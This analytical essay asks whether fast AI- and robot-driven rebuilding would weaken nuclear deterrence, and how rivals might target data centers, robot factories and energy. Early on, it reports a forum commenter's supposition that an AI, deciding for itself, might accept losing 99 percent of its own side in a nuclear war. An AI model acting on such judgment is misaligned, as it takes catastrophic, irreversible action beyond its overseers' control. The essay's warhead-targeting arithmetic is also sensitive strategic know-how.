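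The argument concerns a country with a large lead in AI and robotics, and runs as follows:

1. A threat of retaliation deters a country partly because the country would lose power for a long time.
2. The leading country's automated industry could rebuild much faster than any past economy.
3. Enough of that industry, its energy supply and its technical knowledge would survive the attack to start rebuilding.
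4. Losses that a country can soon make good deter it less than lasting ones.

Therefore retaliation would deter the leading country less than it deters other countries. No source found makes this whole argument, so the four premises are reconstructed from points that different people have published.

### The published pieces

The closest statement of this idea is a reader's comment under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter thinks AI can make a country "much less sensitive to damage from a second strike," because the country can disperse its AI infrastructure and restore lost AI systems from backups or surviving copies. The commenter also says an AI might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild. That last claim is about an AI deciding for itself, which is different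 from a government deciding with citizens to lose.

The post's author partly agreed, arguing that a country or an AI that is easy to rebuild needs a smaller lead before it is willing to strike, because it can accept immediate damage for a long-term gain. But states that care about their civilians are much easier to threaten.

Most writers on AI and nuclear deterrence ask how a country might prevent retaliation, not how it might recover. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and the end of mutual assured destruction, described three ways to prevent retaliation in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. A country could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons, disable the rival's command system, or build much better missile defenses.

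Pimpale comes a little closer to this question in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He says the feasibility of a first strike depends partly on the attacker's willingness to lose "a city or two", and thinks authoritarian regimes and countries already at war may accept more damage. But he expects AI to help the attacker mainly by finding submarines and mobile launchers, making weapons more accurate, and shooting down surviving missiles.

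The case for very fast industrial growth comes from economic forecasts. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage, but it does not discuss nuclear retaliation.

### What rebuilding cannot restore

Rebuilding factories quickly would not replace the people killed. Suppose an attack kills 40 million of Corland's 100 million people, and robots restore its prewar output within three years. Output per person would then be two thirds higher than before the war, but a population growing by 1 percent a year would take about 51 years to return to 100 million. A government that cares about losing 40 million citizens has almost as much reason to avoid the war as it had before it acquired the robots.

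The first premise is only that lasting loss of power is part of what deters. That is hard to dispute, but how large a part it plays is much less clear. Carter's advisers disagreed in 1979 about whether Soviet leaders feared most for their population or for their military power and political control. If deterrence rests mainly on the threat to population, rebuilding quickly would remove only a small part of the threat.

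Leaders may also fear for themselves. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz 2026) examines four crises, including the Cuban missile crisis and the 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union. It calls such crises "intensely personal" and argues that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions did not feel that a superior arsenal gave them leverage. The paper is about weapons rather than recovery, but an advantage in either depends on the idea that one's own country would come out of a war better than its adversary. If having more warheads did not reassure leaders in a crisis, a forecast of industrial output three years after the war might not either.

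Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and that if it escaped a first strike, the attacker would probably lose "any meaningful notion of victory."

However, automation might change how much a government minds losing its people. The LessWrong post describes a "perverse strategic incentive" for states to stop caring about civilians once industry can run without them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, has a related worry about domestic politics. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but full automation "could make every state a petrostate," he writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

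The ability to rebuild would weaken deterrence more in a dictatorship with a small, well-sheltered ruling group than in a democracy, because industry and power would make up more of what the rulers had to lose. Even so, the dictator would have to expect the shelter to work and expect to keep control of whatever was left outside it.

### How fast robots could build robots

In an industrial explosion, automated factories build more and better automated factories, so production keeps doubling. Davidson and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, expect AI to direct human workers first, then robots to replace them, and eventually very small machines to do much of the building. Their estimate for the robot stage assumes today's physical technology and plentiful AI that can operate machines as well as people operate their own bodies.

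The first of Davidson and Hadshar's two methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to slightly less than half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they had produced nothing but more buildings and equipment, they could have doubled the stock in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI control could make factories two to four times as productive, but that the time needed to build complex plants would slow the doubling. They settle on a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

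In the second method, a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year by running day and night, so it pays for itself in five months. But a robot industry growing that fast would soon have to build its own factories, and building them quickly costs more. These costs raise the doubling time to one or two years, and replacing expensive human planning with AI lowers it to about one year.

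Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough note, and it is not entirely consistent, since an appendix puts the initial doubling time at "a few years." They think doublings could eventually take only days or weeks, largely because fruit flies and rats can multiply that fast. These animals show that physics allows such growth, but robots would also have to build power stations, which animals don't need.

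Binder reaches a similar initial figure from the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which cover 402 industries. If machines did all the work and the economy reinvested as much as it could, physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half of what it produced, output would double every 20 months.

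Binder does not use his estimate to predict recovery, but if someone did, it would share some of the weaknesses of the optimistic recovery studies of the 1960s and 1970s, which used the same kind of table. His model calculates the fastest an economy can grow when its industries are in the right proportions to one another. A nuclear attack would upset those proportions, perhaps leaving plenty of robots and too little electricity.

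Binder simulated the start of an industrial explosion, supposing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost, arrived today. In his simulation, the economy has very few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them, so total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again. A bombed economy would probably grow more like this than like the balanced economy. Davidson and Hadshar also expect existing factories and human workers to speed up the first doublings, and an attack would leave fewer of both.

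### Robotics in 2026

No country has an industry that can reproduce itself. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the best recent estimates of world robot production in 2025 and how fast it had been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
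| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The short doubling time for humanoids is weak evidence that an industrial explosion is starting, because a very small number is easy to double. Most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work, and buyers want them mainly for research or marketing. The number of robotic arms, which have worked in factories for decades, is growing far more slowly. People run the factories that make all these robots, so the doubling times are a poor guide to how fast robots could build one another.

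Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. They think the world could clearly make 1.5 million to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 million to 10 million. They left out robots building robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

Much of the delay would come from building factories. With unlimited money, a new one might take six to nine months to build in China but two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, with massive government funding and no bomb damage at home.

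Binder wrote in August 2026 that existing AI systems were "not close to AGI," although they could already run robot arms and fly drones. He thinks AGI could arrive in 2030 or 2050. A country attacked in 2026 would have much better software for planning its recovery than one attacked in 1979, but it would still need people to do most of the building.

### What would have to survive

AI could help most by making up for lost expertise. If AI systems had the skills of the engineers and metallurgists killed in an attack, a single surviving copy could replace them all, given enough computers and electricity to run it. AI might also help with the management problems that worried researchers in the 1970s, such as finding out what supplies were left and matching workers to undamaged plants.

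AI could speed rebuilding even before robots were common. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise the physical output of human labor about tenfold. AI would use phones or other sensors to give workers expert guidance, companies would plan better, and many office workers would move to manual jobs. For a country left with 15 percent of its output, even a fraction of that gain would be extremely valuable. But a country that had already made the gain before the war could not make it again, and its survivors would have to rebuild to a higher prewar level of output. Survivors would also need working phones and networks, and a reason to follow the AI's instructions.

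Automating almost every task would not remove the need for particular people. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labor, because everyone who had done the other 19 tasks could switch to the remaining one. By the same reasoning, a country with 60 percent of its people left could still reach twelve times its prewar production. The number of survivors is therefore unlikely to limit growth, but a lack of particular skills could. For example, the remaining task might be repairing the machines that make computer chips, and the few hundred people who knew how to do it might all have lived in a city that was destroyed.

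Dependence on foreign suppliers is a more immediate difficulty. Each humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. According to Denain and Rivière, world production of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Many suppliers are in the same Chinese manufacturing clusters as the companies that assemble robots, while the older suppliers are in Japan.

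If the United States were the leading country and was at war with China, its robot makers could lose suppliers on the first day, even if no weapon hit any of them. China would have more of the industry at home, but it would be concentrated in a few places.

Someone would also need the authority to decide what the surviving factories made. AI systems might keep production going under their old instructions for a while, but those instructions could have factories building cars when the country had run out of transformers. If several officials or army commanders each claimed to be in charge, the country could lose months of rebuilding even if its robots still worked.

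A shortage of one essential input would limit growth as well as lower the starting point. A small surviving base can double quickly only if every input it needs doubles too. If the survivors can't make reducers or chips, the number of robots will stop growing when the stocks run out, however fast it grew before the war. The surviving 1 percent in the LessWrong comment would therefore have to include the means to make every essential input.

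### Recovery times and relative position

The earlier recovery formula is easier to use here with a doubling time, d, in place of a yearly growth rate. If a share s of output survives, the time needed to regain the prewar level is

T = d × log₂(1/s)

The table compares a doubling time of three years, one reading of "a few years," with the one-year estimate.

| Output that survives | Recovery if output doubles every 3 years | Recovery if output doubles every year |
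|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 5.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 15 percent | 8.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 percent | 19.9 years | 6.6 years |

These figures give the fourth premise some support. With 30 percent surviving and output doubling every year, the country loses about nine months of prewar output before it recovers. At 10 percent annual growth, which would be fast by historical standards, it would lose more than five years' worth. Some governments would accept losing nine months of production for a large enough gain, if production were all they lost.

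But the formula assumes that growth starts at once. If new factories take two years to open, the fastest recovery from 30 percent takes 3.7 years, about as long as the United States fought in the Second World War. In that time, a rival or a country that had stayed out of the war could seize territory, take over the recovering country's alliances or extract concessions from it. American planners in 1974 wanted a reserve force partly for this kind of coercion.

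Fast growth also makes lost time matter more. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Suppose two equal countries both double their output every year, and one loses 70 percent of its industry while the other loses nothing. The damaged country regains its prewar output in less than two years, but its output stays at 30 percent of its rival's for as long as both keep growing at that rate. If the rival doubles only every two years, the damaged country catches up in about three and a half years.

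The argument is more persuasive when a war damages both sides and only one can rebuild quickly. Suppose the leading country produces 200 units a year before the war and its rival 100, and each keeps 30 percent of its output. If the leading country doubles its output every year and its rival every three years, they produce 480 and 60 units after three years. The leading country's advantage has grown from 2:1 to 8:1, which would count as success by the standard of relative power in NUWEP-74. However, a third country that stayed out of the war, and started with 100 units and the leading country's technology, would be producing 800.

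The leading country would also have less reason to fight. Without a war, the same growth rates would have taken it to 1,600 units and its rival to 200 in three years, which is also eight to one. The war would have killed a great many people without increasing its relative lead, unless its attack did proportionately more damage than the retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a country with self-replicating factories might only need to "outgrow and outlast" a rival such as Russia. The prospect of fast recovery would be more likely to tempt a country into war if it expected to lose its lead soon, or if it was already in a crisis and did not want to back down.

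### Believing in recovery

A government acts on what it expects to happen, so being able to rebuild quickly will not make it bolder if it doubts that it can. If it wrongly believes it can rebuild quickly, it may take risks it would otherwise have avoided and discover its mistake only after the war.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues more generally that both technological progress and states' beliefs about it can affect the risks they take in using AI in the nuclear domain. Those beliefs may be least reliable when technology is changing fastest. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people in such a period might not understand the strategic implications of the latest technologies, and could make big errors while acting in ways that seemed reasonable.

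A mistaken belief in fast recovery would be hard to correct because nobody could test it without a war. Officials who had watched their country's industry double every year might assume the same growth rate from a lower starting point, without accounting for lost suppliers and dead engineers. Cold War precedents for such optimism include Thomas Jones's estimate that the Soviet Union would recover in two to four years and the milder assumptions in later Soviet models.

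A president might still be skeptical. Lalwani asked in the 80,000 Hours interview whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. Intelligence officers could check some of those locations, but they would have no comparable way to check a forecast that the country would be back to normal in 20 months.

A government's belief in fast rebuilding would probably affect how it behaved in a crisis more than whether it planned a surprise attack. According to Winter-Levy, contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on which side is willing to run the greater risk of escalation. A government that thought its losses would be temporary might hold out longer, especially if its opponent had no such hope. The LessWrong post likewise expresses less concern about leaders starting a nuclear war to win it than about their seizing resources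 or negotiating through brinkmanship.

If the rival concluded that its retaliation no longer frightened the leading country much, it could lose confidence in its deterrent even though all its missiles still worked. Horowitz expects states with less confidence in their second-strike forces to be more likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways that could speed up escalation. The rival could also look for targets whose loss would make rebuilding slow again.

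## Whether rivals would retarget data centers, robot factories and energy supply

If a rival saw that the leading country was counting on AI and robots to replace its losses, it could retarget its weapons at the data centers, robot factories and energy supply that rebuilding would need. The argument that fast rebuilding would protect the leading country assumes that the rival would keep the same target list even as that country's industry changed.

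This reply claims that the rival would want to attack the leader's means of recovery, that it could find and destroy enough of them, and that doing so would cancel the leader's advantage. Each of these claims could be true without the others.

The political scientist James Fearon makes a broader version of the argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. If a state used advanced AI to try to escape nuclear vulnerability, he expects its rivals to try hard to restore it, and he thinks even a much weaker state would have many ways to do so. For example, a rival facing excellent missile defenses could smuggle small nuclear devices into the leading state's territory. Fearon doesn't discuss recovery, but a rival willing to go that far would almost certainly be willing to retarget its missiles, which is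 much easier.

### Whether a rival would want to

The closest precedent is the American guidance of 1974, which assigned weapons first to targets critical to Soviet recovery. American planners were not facing an enemy whose industry could double every year. A rival facing such an enemy would have a stronger reason to attack its recovery, especially if the enemy's leaders had publicly said they were relying on that recovery.

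The rest of the Cold War record gives the claim less support, because American officials had stopped declaring the prevention of an adversary's recovery as an aim by 1980, and Soviet planners apparently never adopted that aim.

A rival could also aim at what robots cannot replace. If robots can rebuild factories in three years, a rival that wants to threaten a lasting loss might put more weapons on cities or on the leadership. A rival that already aims at cities might see no need to change its targets. A rival therefore has the strongest motive to target recovery when it believes that the leader's government cares more about its postwar power than about its citizens, or when it expects to survive the war and compete with the leader afterwards.

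The best-known current proposal to threaten AI facilities aims to prevent a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, rather than to prevent its postwar recovery. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to produce such AI, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. An attacker might start by covertly spoiling an AI system's training and eventually resort to physical attacks on data centers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of this debate, includes strikes on the energy supply for AI training among the possibilities.

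Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on the threat of preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Recovery targeting is a form of retaliation, although some of the same buildings might be targets in both.

| | Stopping an AI project (MAIM) | Preventing rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| When the attack comes | Before the project succeeds, probably in peacetime or a crisis | During or after a nuclear war |
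| Purpose | Deny a rival a decisive lead | Keep an enemy from regaining its power |
| Likely means | Sabotage and cyberattacks, with missiles as a late step | Nuclear weapons |
| What the attacker must disable | The projects closest to superintelligence | Enough computing, industry or energy to stop growth |
| How long the effect must last | Until the states reach a more stable arrangement | Years or decades |

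Much of the criticism of MAIM is about how a state would know when to attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point to unclear red lines, poor visibility into other countries' projects, and the difficulty of telling who carried out an attack. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, focuses on visibility. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also questions whether the threat is credible.

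These objections apply less to recovery targeting. A large nuclear attack would unmistakably cross a red line, and its victim would know who had launched it. The victim also wouldn't have to judge how close the attacker's researchers were to superintelligence. Visibility would still matter, because the rival would need to know before the war what the leader's rebuilding would depend on.

Another criticism, from Michael Mazarr of RAND in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a serious objection to a threat meant to be carried out in peacetime, but it doesn't apply to a country that is already retaliating for a nuclear attack.

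MAIM therefore gives limited evidence of motive. It shows that serious analysts consider data centers and their power supply worth threatening, but their aim is to prevent a rival's future lead, and their proposal is not government policy. Karl Mueller of RAND comes closer to the wartime case in his chapter of the Kreps collection, noting that in a war over Taiwan, either the United States or China might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its military or economic power.

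### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

A government has already attacked commercial data centers during a war. On March 1, 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. The company confirmed that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that one landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to put out fires caused more damage.

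Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had outages. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. Amazon would not comment on that claim. An American defense contractor said the military keeps its more sensitive data in the United States.

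Reports from later in the war are less complete. In July, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes this claim to Iranian state-linked media, and it should be treated as unconfirmed. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon data centers in both countries were still offline. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that some customers had permanently lost data.

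If the stated reason was sincere, Iran treated the Bahrain site as war-supporting infrastructure. Nothing in the reports suggests Iran wanted to slow anyone's postwar recovery. The attacks are good evidence that a commercial data center can become a wartime target, but not that a government would choose one to prevent rebuilding.

The drone strikes are more informative about repairs. A few drones put sites out of service for more than six months, in countries that could still import equipment and hire contractors. Repairs would presumably take longer after a nuclear war. However, an owner may have little reason to rebuild quickly while the site is still within range of the same enemy, so the delay doesn't measure how fast a determined government could have reopened the sites.

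The damage was also local. Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions, and those with copies of their data elsewhere could do so. A country that kept copies of its AI systems in many places could similarly lose a building without losing the software, though it would still need enough working computers to run it.

### What a rival could find and hit

By the mid-1970s, Soviet crews could change a missile's target within minutes. It is harder to identify the places whose loss would prevent rebuilding and to spare enough weapons for them.

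Large AI data centers are easy to find. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a country cannot easily put them underground. An attacker could find a power station just as easily.

Published figures show that computing capacity is quite concentrated. Researchers working with Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the large AI clusters they had catalogued, and China about 15 percent. Their catalogue covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. The International Energy Agency reported the same year that nearly half of American data center capacity was in five regional clusters.

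Such figures are of little use for estimating how many warheads a rival would need, because a regional cluster may contain many buildings across several counties, and a national share does not measure the distance between sites. One can conclude only that a large part of the computing would be in a limited number of areas, and that the country would lose much of it in any heavy attack.

But rebuilding may not need most of that capacity. The largest data centers exist mainly to train new AI systems or to serve very many users. To direct repairs, a country would only need to run systems it had already trained, and smaller, more scattered sites could do that. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that AI projects are hard to hide therefore applies more strongly to a country racing to superintelligence than to one trying to keep enough AI running to rebuild.

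An attack on energy supply would probably limit physical rebuilding before it limited computing, because robot factories and the plants that make their materials would need far more electricity than data centers. Data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, and roughly 4 percent of American electricity. If a third of a country's power supply survived an attack, it would be several times what its data centers had used before the war, though it would still have to reach them.

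Factories are harder to count, because an economy in which robots make more robots would depend on many plants, some small and most ordinary-looking. Mueller writes that the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it difficult to attack effectively, and that crippling it would take more than a few small strikes. A rival could find large plants in satellite images, but a workshop that makes an essential part may look like any other warehouse.

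To attack data centers, robot factories and energy supply, a rival would have to divert warheads from other targets. If it expects 160 warheads to reach their targets and assigns 60 of them to the leader's means of recovery, it has 100 left for everything else. It might have to spare some military bases, which would leave the leader with stronger forces after the war. The rival would divert fewer warheads if it already planned to attack urban industry. Many power stations and factories are in or near cities, so such a plan may already cover a large part of the leader's means of recovery.

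A rival with thousands of warheads could add recovery targets and still cover most of its other targets, but one with a few hundred would have to choose which to give up. Neither could be confident of finding every small site.

### What a heavier attack would add

Even a successful attack might do less than the rival hoped. Suppose the rival's original plan would leave the leader with 30 percent of its industry, and retargeting would cut this to 3 percent. Making up this tenfold difference would take log₂(10), or about 3.3, extra doublings, whatever the starting point, and the time needed would depend on the growth rate.

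| Growth after the war | Recovery from 30 percent | Recovery from 3 percent | Delay added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 41 years | 119 years | 78 years |
| 10 percent a year | 13 years | 37 years | 24 years |
| Output doubles every 3 years | 5.2 years | 15.2 years | 10 years |
| Output doubles every year | 1.7 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |

The heavier attack would set an ordinary economy back by most of a century, but one that doubled every year by only a little over three years. The leader would still be much weaker in the meantime.

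The extra destruction also takes many more warheads. Suppose the leader's industry consists of 400 equal-sized plants, and each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying its target. One warhead per plant leaves 40 percent of the industry on average. A second round of 400 leaves 16 percent, a third 6.4 percent and a fourth 2.6 percent. If the rival cannot see which plants have survived, it has to fire at all of them again in each round, so cutting the surviving share from 30 percent to 3 percent takes about 1,000 more warheads.

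Those 1,000 warheads would set back an economy growing at 3 percent a year by 78 years, but would set back one that doubles every year by only 3.3 years. Simply destroying more industry would therefore be a much worse use of weapons against a fast-growing economy.

These calculations assume that whatever survives can start growing at its full rate. Retargeting could prevent fast recovery by making that assumption false, which would require destroying an input that the leader cannot soon replace or leaving too few kinds of plant to work together. Otherwise, the rival would have to keep undoing the growth by striking again with weapons held in reserve.

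### Removing an input the leader cannot soon replace

This is the old search for a bottleneck, applied to an economy that can rebuild most things quickly. Suppose the leader keeps 30 percent of its industry but loses every plant that makes one part needed for new machines. Existing machines can keep running without the part, but stocks for building new ones last one year, and replacing the plants takes five.

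In the first year, output doubles from 30 percent of the prewar level to 60 percent. It stays there for four years, until the new plants open, and regains the prewar level after about 5.7 years. Without the loss of that part, recovery would have taken 1.7 years. The rival has delayed recovery by four years without destroying much more of the leader's output, a longer delay than it achieved by cutting all of the leader's industry to 3 percent.

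The result depends almost entirely on the missing plants taking five years to build. If robots could build them in one year, the stocks would cover the gap and the attack would add no delay. An economy that can make almost anything quickly has few such bottlenecks, and these would come from things that extra robots do not speed up much. Examples might include unwritten knowledge, equipment that only foreign companies can make, and processes that take a fixed time however many machines work on them.

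Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. That would limit the leader's growth gradually if most of its existing computers survived. But if most were destroyed, the leader would have to rebuild without much help from AI until it could make or import more, and its doubling time would be longer when it mattered most.

The rival would also have to identify the right input before the war. American analysts could not agree on whether the Soviet economy had such a weakness. An economy that changes completely every few years would be even harder to assess, because last year's bottleneck might no longer exist.

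### Leaving less than a working set

An economy of robots that build robots needs at least one surviving plant of every essential kind, along with the energy to run the plants and the transport to connect them. A country left with 30 percent of its plants may still have all of these when a country left with 3 percent does not. The second country could then be behind by far more than the 3.3 doublings it takes to grow from 3 percent to 30 percent, because it might not be able to grow at all.

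A simple model shows how much this depends on the number of copies. Say that the leader needs ten kinds of plant and has the same number of each. If each plant survives with probability s, independently of the others, and there are n copies of each kind, the chance that at least one of every kind survives is

(1 − (1 − s)^n)^10

| Copies of each kind | Chance of a complete set if 30 percent of plants survive | If 3 percent survive |
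|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 percent | Almost none |
| 20 | 99 percent | Less than 0.1 percent |
| 50 | Almost certain | 9 percent |
| 150 | Almost certain | 90 percent |

If the leader has 20 plants of each kind, the heavier attack makes a nearly certain restart nearly impossible, but if it has 150 of each, the attack probably only delays the restart. The leader's protection therefore depends at least as much on how many plants it has of the rarest kind as on how large its industry is.

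Some of the model's assumptions favor the leader. Plants close together would not survive or fail independently, and a complete set scattered over a continent is of little use if nobody can move parts between the plants. One surviving plant of each kind would also be a very small base to start from. But ordinary workshops, older machines and human labor could replace some missing plants, and the leader could import others, so an incomplete set might slow growth rather than prevent it.

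A rival would find the threshold hard to aim for, just as American planners did not know how close the Soviet economy would be to collapse. But the leader would not know where the threshold was either, and this uncertainty matters more for deterrence than for war planning. To deter the leader, the rival only needs to make it doubt that recovery would be fast, even if the rival is not sure its attack would prevent recovery. A list of 400 plants that might include every essential kind would give a careful government good reason for doubt.

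### Later strikes on rebuilding

The rival could also wait and attack whatever the leader rebuilt, as Allied bombers did with German fuel plants and as the American reserve force of 1974 might have done. An attacker that can see what has survived wastes far fewer warheads. In the example with 400 plants, reducing the surviving industry from 30 percent to 3 percent would take about 180 warheads if the rival could check the result of each shot, and about 1,000 if it could not.

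Keeping a fast-growing economy down would still use up weapons quickly. A leader left with 120 of its 400 plants would have 240 a year later if its industry doubled annually. The rival would have to destroy 120 plants every year to bring the total back to 120, which would take about 200 warheads each time. If the same industry grew by 3 percent a year, the rival would need only about six warheads a year.

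Waiting also makes the attack harder. Halving the leader's industry always sets it back by one doubling, but if that industry doubles every year, there are twice as many plants to destroy after each year of delay. The same number of warheads then destroys half as large a share of the industry. This gives the rival a reason to strike the recovery base immediately, whereas a planner facing a slowly growing enemy could postpone that attack without losing much.

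Later strikes make much more sense when the rival aims them at a bottleneck. If the leader needed five years to replace ten plants, the rival could destroy the replacements just before they opened. Each attack would use about 17 warheads and destroy five years of work, so a modest reserve might be enough for several.

That reserve would have to outlast the war by years. A submarine can hide for months but eventually needs food and repairs, and the rival's ports might have been destroyed. The rival would also have to locate the rebuilt plants, perhaps without satellites, and get orders to the crews. Meanwhile, besides civilian goods, the leader's factories could be producing sensors, drones and missile defenses that would make the reserve easier to find and its missiles easier to shoot down.

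The leader would probably still have nuclear weapons and could retaliate for each strike. The rival might therefore do better to threaten later strikes than to carry them out, offering to leave the leader's rebuilding alone in exchange for concessions. For the threat to work, the leader would only need to believe that the rival still had some of its reserve.

### The leader's answers

The leader could prepare for retargeting. Mueller lists several ways to make an attack on AI facilities less likely to succeed, including active defenses, concealment, hardening, spare capacity and the ability to rebuild. He points out that a country pays most of the cost up front, and that an incomplete scheme may be worth little because an attacker can aim at the weak points that remain.

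Dispersal is the most direct answer to a short target list. It raises the number of copies, which mattered most in the example of the working set. But many small plants usually cost more to run than a few large ones, and private companies may see no reason to pay the difference. The rival could then attack what the small sites share, such as power and transport, which are harder to duplicate than factories.

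A country could stockpile spare parts for a year or two and hide copies of its AI software almost anywhere. It could not store enough electricity to run its factories, and spare computers become outdated within a few years. A rival would have to find the stocks or wait for the leader to use them up.

Placing data centers, robot factories and energy supply abroad puts part of the recovery base outside the main attack, and an ally with intact factories could help recovery more than any bunker. But the rival could threaten the host country, as Iran did by hitting American-owned facilities in the Gulf. The host might respond by closing the sites or staying out of the war. It could also keep the sites' output for itself.

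Missile defenses would be most useful if the rival did not know what they were protecting. Suppose the leader has 200 sites and enough perfect interceptors to protect 20 of them from two warheads each. If it keeps the choice secret, a rival with 200 warheads can destroy 180 sites, but 20 will survive. To be sure of destroying them all, the rival would need three warheads per site, or 600. Real interceptors would miss some warheads, and the rival could use decoys or Fearon's smuggled bombs. But the leader only has to save a complete working set of its industry, which is much easier than protecting its cities.

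A leader whose industry really was doubling every year could add sites faster than a rival with a conventional economy could add warheads, so it might gain the advantage over time. In the early years, the rival would have the advantage because the advanced plants would still be few and dependent on particular suppliers. The leader could therefore look most threatening to its rival shortly before its means of recovery became hard to destroy.

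### Effects on civilians

Attacking the means of rebuilding would kill many people, even if the rival aimed only at industry. Hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators depend on the same energy supply as robot factories. An attack severe enough to keep the economy from restarting would probably also leave survivors without enough food, particularly in a country that relied on machines for farming and transport.

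Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large data centers in remote places, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. Mueller mentions that a government could instead put vulnerable assets near civilians, because the prospect of heavy casualties would make its threat to escalate more believable. A leading state that dispersed its recovery base among ordinary towns to protect it would endanger civilians in much the same way, whether or not it meant to.

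The leading country's success could also put its people in more danger. If dispersal and defenses protected its industry but not its cities, the rival might go back to threatening mainly the cities. Fast rebuilding would then have led the rival to aim more weapons at civilians without making the leading country any harder to deter, unless its government had stopped caring about those civilians.

### Effects on stability

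Experts disagree about whether protecting AI facilities would make war less likely. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI sector more resilient to deter conflict. Mazarr also bases his alternative to MAIM on resilience. He compares it with the secure retaliatory forces of the Cold War, which gave neither side a reason to strike first.

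Hendrycks and Khoja worry more that a state which hardened its AI projects while refusing transparency would confirm its rivals' suspicions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

Both views can be right about different amounts of protection. If a country's AI sector can survive sabotage or a few conventional missiles, rivals are not tempted to make a small attack, and no one's nuclear deterrent is threatened. But a country that expects to rebuild within three years of full nuclear retaliation might badly frighten its rivals. Scattered data centers and spare factories would serve both purposes, so a rival would struggle to tell which one the country had in mind.

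A frightened rival with a small arsenal would probably build more warheads so that it could target the leader's recovery without giup other targets. Fearon expects this kind of arms buildup to follow any serious threat to a state's ability to retaliate, and considers the resulting arms race dangerous as well as costly. The rival might also hold more warheads in reserve for later strikes, which would give the leader more reason to look for them early in a war.

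The danger would be greatest while the leader's recovery base was growing but still vulnerable. A rival that expected its retaliation to lose much of its effect within a few years might consider attacking the new factories and data centers before then. Recovery targeting would then become the kind of preventive threat that MAIM describes, and the critics' objections about unclear red lines and poor visibility would fully apply.
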